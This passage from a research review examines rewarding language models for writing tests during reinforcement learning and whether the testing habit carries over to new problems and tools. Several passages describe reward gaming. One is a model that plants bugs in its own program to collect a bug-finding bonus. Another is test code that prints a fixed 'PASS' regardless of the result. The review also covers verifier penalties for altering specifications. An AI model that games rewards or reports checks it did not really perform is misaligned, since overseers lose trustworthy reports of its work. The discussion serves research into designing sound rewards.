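Xu and colleagues also derive a condition for when selection by tests works. Let α be the probability that a test is wrong and δ the probability that a test is both valid and exposes a given faulty program, taking the program that is hardest to expose. If *K* independent tests choose among *N* programs, at least one of them correct, the probability of choosing a faulty one is at most

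$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

The early stage of training reduces α and the later one increases δ. The formula is only a loose guide. With 16 programs and one test for each, as in the main experiment, it gives a guarantee only if δ exceeds α by at least 0.58. With four tests for each program, the required margin falls to 0.29. In practice, using four tests instead of one raised the smaller model's score from 20.5 to 22.1 per cent.

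### What the training system has to know

All of these rewards depend on information that the model won't have when someone uses it:

| Work | What the training system uses to score a test |
|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | a correct solution, and hidden tests for the next program |
| Deng and colleagues | a validator, a correct solution, an output checker and hidden tests |
| Ma and colleagues | a validator and two programs known to differ |
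| Liu and colleagues | a correct program and a faulty one |
| Xu and colleagues | a correct solution and a faulty program |

Many contest problems already have validators and output checkers, such as those supplied with CodeContests+. Where they are missing, writing them can take considerable work. For the USACO problems, Deng and colleagues had experienced competitive programmers write 39 validators and six special output checkers. Ma and colleagues had a language model write their validators and kept those that accepted all of the team's most reliable tests. This takes less human work, but such a validator can still overlook a constraint.

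Training without a correct solution can still require trusted answers. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of CURE, which trains a programmer and a tester together without reference programs but still uses correct unit tests to decide which generated programs are right.

Some rewards for testing don't require known correct answers. Fuzzing, for example, tries many inputs on a program to find crashes and security holes. Masud and colleagues describe fuzzing systems that reward a model for reaching parts of a program that other inputs rarely reach. A crash is itself evidence of a fault, but reaching a line of code doesn't show that its result is right, so this reward would not expose the greedy coin program.

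The trusted answers can also be wrong. The cow program had passed every official test, and so had another program that treated the number 0 as a missing constraint. Arbiter found a 14-character input that made the second program fail. Deng and colleagues add 0.10 to the reward for a valid counterexample to a program that the official tests accepted, so that the model doesn't lose reward for contradicting those tests. Ma and colleagues found two programs that a benchmark had marked correct but that gave different answers, 159 and 167, for the same list of seven numbers.

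### When a model tests its own program

Rewarding a model for finding bugs is straightforward when it didn't write the program. When the model tests its own program, it can get that reward only if the program has a bug. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct final program and 0.1 for a test that exposes a bug along the way. The model then earns 1 for writing a correct program at once, but 1.1 for planting a bug, catching it and repairing it.

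Jin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the testing reward away from the turns that write programs. GRPO with one reward per attempt, as Zheng and colleagues use it, can't make that separation, because every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. A developer who replaced the python-stress bonus with a bonus for discovered bugs would therefore risk rewarding the model for writing bugs as well as for finding them.

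*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tries the model's tests on other programs instead. It trains agents to repair software and write a test for each repair. The agents make several attempts at each issue, and the training system runs each attempt's test on the other attempts' repairs. A test earns reward for rejecting the incorrect repairs, so an agent gains nothing by planting a bug in its own. The system also checks that the test executes the lines the repair changed.

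A correct repair always earns a higher total reward than an incorrect one, however good the tests are. An incorrect repair can still earn credit for its test if the test catches all the faulty versions used for scoring. When every repair in a group fails, the attempts with the best tests therefore get above-average rewards, and training reinforces their mistaken repairs along with their tests. The python-stress bonus has the same side effect, but under this scheme an attempt must include a test that can detect a faulty repair to get the extra reward.

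## Whether the habit of testing carries over to new problems and tools

A testing bonus exists only during training, so developers who use one hope the model will keep testing afterwards. The habit may carry over in some ways but not others. A model might still test its programs on new contest problems, but stop when it has only an ordinary terminal instead of the tool it learned with. A model trained with three rounds of testing might use three rounds well but waste the next twenty. It might also test programs but never check an answer in chemistry.

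In each case, testing more and solving more are separate results. Zheng and colleagues' narrow-coverage model submitted its palindrome program even after its own timing test showed that the program ran out of time. The models in *Diversity Over Frequency* became more accurate even as they nearly stopped calling tools. A higher score on a new benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model tested more, and most studies of transfer report mainly scores.

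### Python-stress on unseen contest problems

Zheng and colleagues publish no usage rate for python-stress on any benchmark, although its separate name makes it easy to track. They also don't count the stress tests that models wrote with the ordinary Python tool. The only evidence is four printed attempts at two hard LiveCodeBench problems, the falling bars and the palindrome. All four attempts include a stress test. The models had by then trained for 3,600 steps with a pass-or-fail reward.

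The habit can survive for a long time without the bonus, but we can't tell from four attempts how common this is. The team chose these problems because the two models did differently on them. Even if it had picked the attempts at random, four out of four would happen about one time in 20 with a true rate of 47 per cent.

The style of the tests carried over too. In an example from the bonus stage, the model has to count the runs of neighbouring boxes whose sweets can be shared equally among some children. It times its solution on lists of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 numbers and prints the size, the time and the word "PASS" for each. "PASS" is written into the print command, so it appears however long the program takes and whatever result it returns. The full-coverage model printed the same kind of line, also with a fixed "PASS", in its palindrome attempt.

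In its falling-bars attempt, the same model used python-stress to check correctness, not speed. It ran its program on the public example, which has four bars, and found that the result didn't match the expected output. Even a published count of python-stress calls would therefore not show how many were timing stress tests.

The bonus is only one possible reason for these calls. The prompt lists python-stress and recommends it for testing efficiency with large inputs. The models had also learned to use it partly by imitating correct attempts from the bonus stage. The team selected those attempts the same way it had after the previous stage, when it cut 804,000 attempts to 276,000 and balanced them by length, task and pattern of tool use. This selection influenced how often the next model saw each kind of test.

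### An ordinary terminal and unfamiliar tools

The agentic coding runs of Zheng and colleagues don't show whether the habit carries over to a terminal, because those models never went through the bonus stage. The models could write and time their own tests, but the team doesn't report how often they did. There is no evidence either way on what a model trained to call python-stress would do with only a terminal.

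The closest study is about unfamiliar tools, although its models don't test programs. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) converts coding problems into about 13,000 small environments. In each one, the model has to call functions that a language model extracted from a known solution, and it can't write a program. In one environment, the model has to find the number closest to 8 in a hidden sorted list. It can get the list's length, look up one position at a time and submit an answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for the calls themselves.

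The team compared each model with itself before training. These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen CodeGym environments | 30.1% | 81.0% |
| τ-bench, airline customer service | 26.8% | 31.2% |
| τ-bench, retail customer service | 41.4% | 54.4% |
| τ²-bench, a later version | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 66.8% | 80.8% |
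| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 24.2% | 29.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge and reasoning | 70.0% | 71.2% |

The average over the six outside benchmarks rose by 7.3 points, about a seventh of the gain on unseen CodeGym environments. For other sizes of Qwen2.5, this average rose by between 2.8 and 4.6 points. The 14-point gain on ALFWorld amounts to seven tasks, since the benchmark was run on only 50.

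Tool calls increased steadily during training, towards the about 44 that the reference solutions need. But the 7-billion-parameter model made the most calls and scored lowest. It often repeated a failed call with identical arguments instead of changing its plan. These counts come from training in CodeGym, so they don't show whether the models also made more tool calls when handling airline bookings.

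Du and colleagues also tried imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Training on 10,000 correct attempts by a stronger model raised the outside average from 42.3 to 47.9 per cent, compared with 49.6 for reinforcement learning. Training on 10,000 reference solutions lowered it to 41.3. Imitating good attempts therefore produced most of the transfer, and it is also how Zheng and colleagues' final models acquired the python-stress habit.

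### Twenty-five rounds after training on three

ReVeal provides the best evidence on extra rounds of writing and testing code. Jin and colleagues trained it with at most three rounds and then ran it for up to 25.

| Problems solved after | 1 round | 3 | 5 | 8 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench V6 | 34.8% | 36.7% | 37.2% | 37.7% | 38.7% |
| CodeContests | 22.3% | not given | 28.1% | 30.4% | 33.6% |

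About half of the 3.9-point gain on LiveCodeBench came after the third round, when the model had gone past the number of rounds it practised in training. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 32.8 per cent, but it wrote only one program per problem, while the self-testing model could write up to 25.

The model is given only its last three rounds, so its input at round 25 is much like its input at the end of a training attempt. This limit doesn't explain the result, because the model solved 38.2 per cent after 15 rounds with the full history and 38.3 per cent with the limit.

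The team also put other models through the same rounds with the same code tool:

| LiveCodeBench V6 | 1 round | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% |
| Trained to write one program | 33.4% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Trained in rounds, reward for the final program only | 32.7% | 35.9% | 36.1% |
| Trained in rounds, all rewards | 34.8% | 37.2% | 37.7% |

Reinforcement learning on contest problems made the model in the second row a better programmer, but it gained nothing from testing and revising its programs. General improvement at programming is therefore not enough to make extra rounds useful.

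Rewarding good tests may not be necessary for a model to improve over additional rounds. The model rewarded only for its final program gained 3.4 points between the first and eighth rounds, while the one with all the rewards gained 2.9. On CodeContests, the model with all the rewards gained more, 8.1 points compared with 7.4. The extra rewards raised scores overall but didn't clearly increase the gains from additional rounds. None of the comparison models ran for 25 rounds, so the later gains might still depend on the extra rewards.

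Practice at revising also turns out to matter less than one might expect. Jin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with a limit of one, three or five rounds:

| Limit in training | 1 round | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 37.3% | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| 3 rounds | 40.6% | 44.1% | 44.5% |
| 5 rounds | 38.6% | 43.1% | 44.0% |

The model limited to one round never revised a program during training, yet revising raised its score by 4.4 points. Training in writing tests may have been enough to produce this gain, or the starting model may already have been able to use test results. Running the 4-billion-parameter starting model through the same rounds would distinguish these possibilities, but the team reports that control only for larger models.

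The gains were similar in size on two benchmarks of short Python functions. After three rounds, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 88.6 per cent of HumanEval+ and 78.9 per cent of MBPP+, compared with 86.0 and 76.2 per cent for the model trained to write one program. Its first programs solved 85.2 per cent of HumanEval+, slightly less than the other model's, so its advantage there, about four of the 164 problems, came from revision.

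These results all concern how well the model uses tests. The prompt includes a request for tests in every round, so the results can't show whether the model would write any without one.

### Proofs in a language absent from training

A program verifier is stricter than a test because it tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification on every possible input. It usually needs annotations to do this. For a program that searches a list from left to right, one annotation might state that the target is not among the elements already checked.

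In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, George Ma, Yuhao Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks. The model either writes annotations for a correct program it is given or writes both the program and the annotations. It has up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, run the program or submit.

The reward comes from the model's best submission, and running the verifier adds nothing to it. A submission gets up to 1 point for the weighted share of required facts it proves and 2 more for a complete proof. It loses 1 point if it changes the specification and 3 if it assumes what it was supposed to prove.

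The team trained separate models on programs in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and on Python programs checked with a verifier called Nagini. It then evaluated them on three suites, none of which it had used in training, and compared them with the same model before reinforcement learning:

| Suite | Training | Annotations only | Program and annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Dafny | Dafny | 54.5% → 70.0% | 67.9% → 92.4% |
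| HumanEval-Nagini | Nagini | 23.1% → 36.4% | 40.7% → 54.4% |
| HumanEval-Verus | Dafny | 9.5% → 13.1% | 17.2% → 36.6% |

Verus checks Rust programs, and neither Rust nor Verus appeared in training. The model's success rate on Verus doubled, which is strong evidence that it learned more than the idioms of Dafny. But the model still called the verifier through a familiar action, read the error messages and revised, so the result doesn't show what it would do if it had to find or set up a checking tool itself.

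The result for annotations alone is much weaker. A gain of 3.6 points is at most six programs, since the suite derives from HumanEval's 164 problems. Perhaps the model did better when it also wrote the program because it could choose one that was easy to prove. The training procedure for that combined task also includes a second model, trained only on annotations, that can complete a proof. George Ma and colleagues used the same procedure for evaluation, so some of the gain on the combined task may come from the second model.

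These scores count proved programs, so they don't measure whether the trained model called the verifier more often or made better use of its output. The team also compared its detailed reward with a pass-or-fail reward, but only on DafnyBench, the collection that supplied the Dafny training programs. On writing programs and annotations, the model scored 93.5 per cent with the detailed reward and 71.0 per cent with the pass-or-fail reward. It is unknown which reward transfers better to Rust.

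A further experiment shows that better proofs need not mean better repairs. The agent had to fix a real Python project and prove a small model of the required behaviour. Without the second model's help, the share of complete proofs rose from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent during training. The share of issues fixed started at 62.4 per cent and peaked at 68.8, but showed no statistically clear upward trend.

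### From mathematics to chemistry

Zhengyu Chen, Jinluan Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models with Python on mathematics problems only. They rewarded correct answers and correctly formatted tool calls, then tested the models on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), TheoremQA (questions that require a theorem) and WebInstruct (questions from many subjects). The table shows the average over the three benchmarks:

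| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| Untrained, with Python | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Trained on mathematics, with Python | 53.2% | 62.0% |

The smaller model scored 14.5 points higher than the untrained model with Python, but only 8.5 points higher than the untrained model without it, because access to Python had lowered the untrained model's score by 6 points. The 8.5-point gain could come from learning to use Python or from practising mathematics, which also appears in TheoremQA. Training the same model on the same problems without Python would separate these two effects, but the comparison doesn't include such a model.

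This study tested the trained 7-billion-parameter model outside its training domain, using WebInstruct. The model took more turns and wrote shorter answers in physics, business, philosophy and biology, as it did in mathematics. The additional turns show that tool use carried over. It is less clear whether the model used these calls to check anything, especially in philosophy, where Python has little obvious use.

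One chemistry example contains a real check. The problem gives the starting pressures of three gases and an equilibrium constant of 0.060, and asks for a pressure at equilibrium. The code substitutes the calculated pressures back into the equation to see whether they reproduce the constant. They do, although the printed output is 0.599, presumably 0.0599 with the decimal point misplaced.

The results table and the accompanying text also disagree about the effect of removing the two-part reward. In the table, the smaller model's WebInstruct score falls from 73.6 to 60.2 per cent, a drop of 13.4 points, but the text gives the drop as 10.2. Small differences in this study therefore deserve little weight. The broad result is more reliable, because three other models of the same size that had learned to use tools on mathematics averaged between 48.9 and 52.1 per cent on the same three benchmarks.

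### A habit of checking, or better use of tools

Better tool use explains much of this evidence without any general habit of checking. An untrained model often makes malformed calls or misreads the output. When Zhengyu Chen and colleagues trained a base model, which had no earlier instruction training, its share of correctly formatted calls rose from 0.3 to 1.0. Such a model can improve in every subject where it has Python, even if it checks its answers no more often. The same explanation fits the customer-service results, where agents must call the right function with the right arguments.

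CodeGym training also improved the 32-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, which it answered without tools, so some of the gain must be more general than skill with tools. Du and colleagues found that their trained agents planned further ahead before acting. However, QwQ-32B, a model already trained for long reasoning, fell from 79.9 to 76.6 per cent on the puzzles while improving on the tool benchmarks.

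In Jin and colleagues' comparison on contest programs, the model that was better at programming gained nothing from extra rounds, which suggests that general improvement is not the whole explanation. Their results support a more specific skill of writing a usable test, reading the result and repairing the program. The Rust results are also consistent with this skill, with a verifier in place of the tests.

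A model has a general habit of checking if it decides to check when nothing in the prompt or procedure asks for it. The increase in self-checks in R1-Code-Interpreter may reflect such a habit, but it occurred without a checking bonus, so it doesn't show whether a bonus creates a lasting habit. Arbiter successfully reviewed another model's olympiad programs, which shows that a testing skill can be useful beyond the programs used in training, but Arbiter was assigned to review them.

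### The same model with and without the bonus

The missing experiment is to train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with the tiered reward and one with a pass-or-fail reward. Both would have python-stress and the same prompt. Each copy's correct attempts would then supply the same number of examples for the supervised stage, and identical pass-or-fail training would follow. A third copy could receive the bonus for running any code at all, to distinguish a habit of testing from a habit of calling tools.

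The evaluation would then change the tool. The possible explanations predict different behaviour from the copy trained with the testing bonus:

| Change | If it learned to check its work | If it learned to call python-stress | If it only became a better programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, new name | Still tests more than the control | Tests about as often as the control | Solves more, tests no more |
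| Only an ordinary terminal | Writes its own timing tests | Rarely tests | Solves more, tests no more |
| Tool reports 0.1 seconds for every run | Notices and tries another check | Keeps calling it and trusts the result | Little change |

The researchers would have to identify tests by reading the code rather than by the tool used, because models can time a program with the ordinary tool and look for wrong answers with python-stress. They should also count how often a test reveals a fault and how often the model then repairs it. Otherwise, a model that prints "PASS" after every run would look like a careful tester.

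A laboratory that can run the original study could also run one more copy. By Zheng and colleagues' figures, the bonus stage took about 4,600 GPU-hours, the supervised stage after it about 260, and each final run another 4,600. One more copy would therefore take about 9,500 GPU-hours, roughly a third of the total for the six final tool-use runs.

Changes in how often a model tests its programs would be much easier to detect than changes in how often it solves problems. Five attempts at each of the 123 hard LiveCodeBench problems give 615 attempts per copy of the model. If attempts were independent, a rise in the testing rate from 20 to 30 per cent would be about four times its standard error. A two-point rise from a solve rate of 35 per cent would be less than one standard error, and reaching two standard errors would take about 37 attempts per problem.
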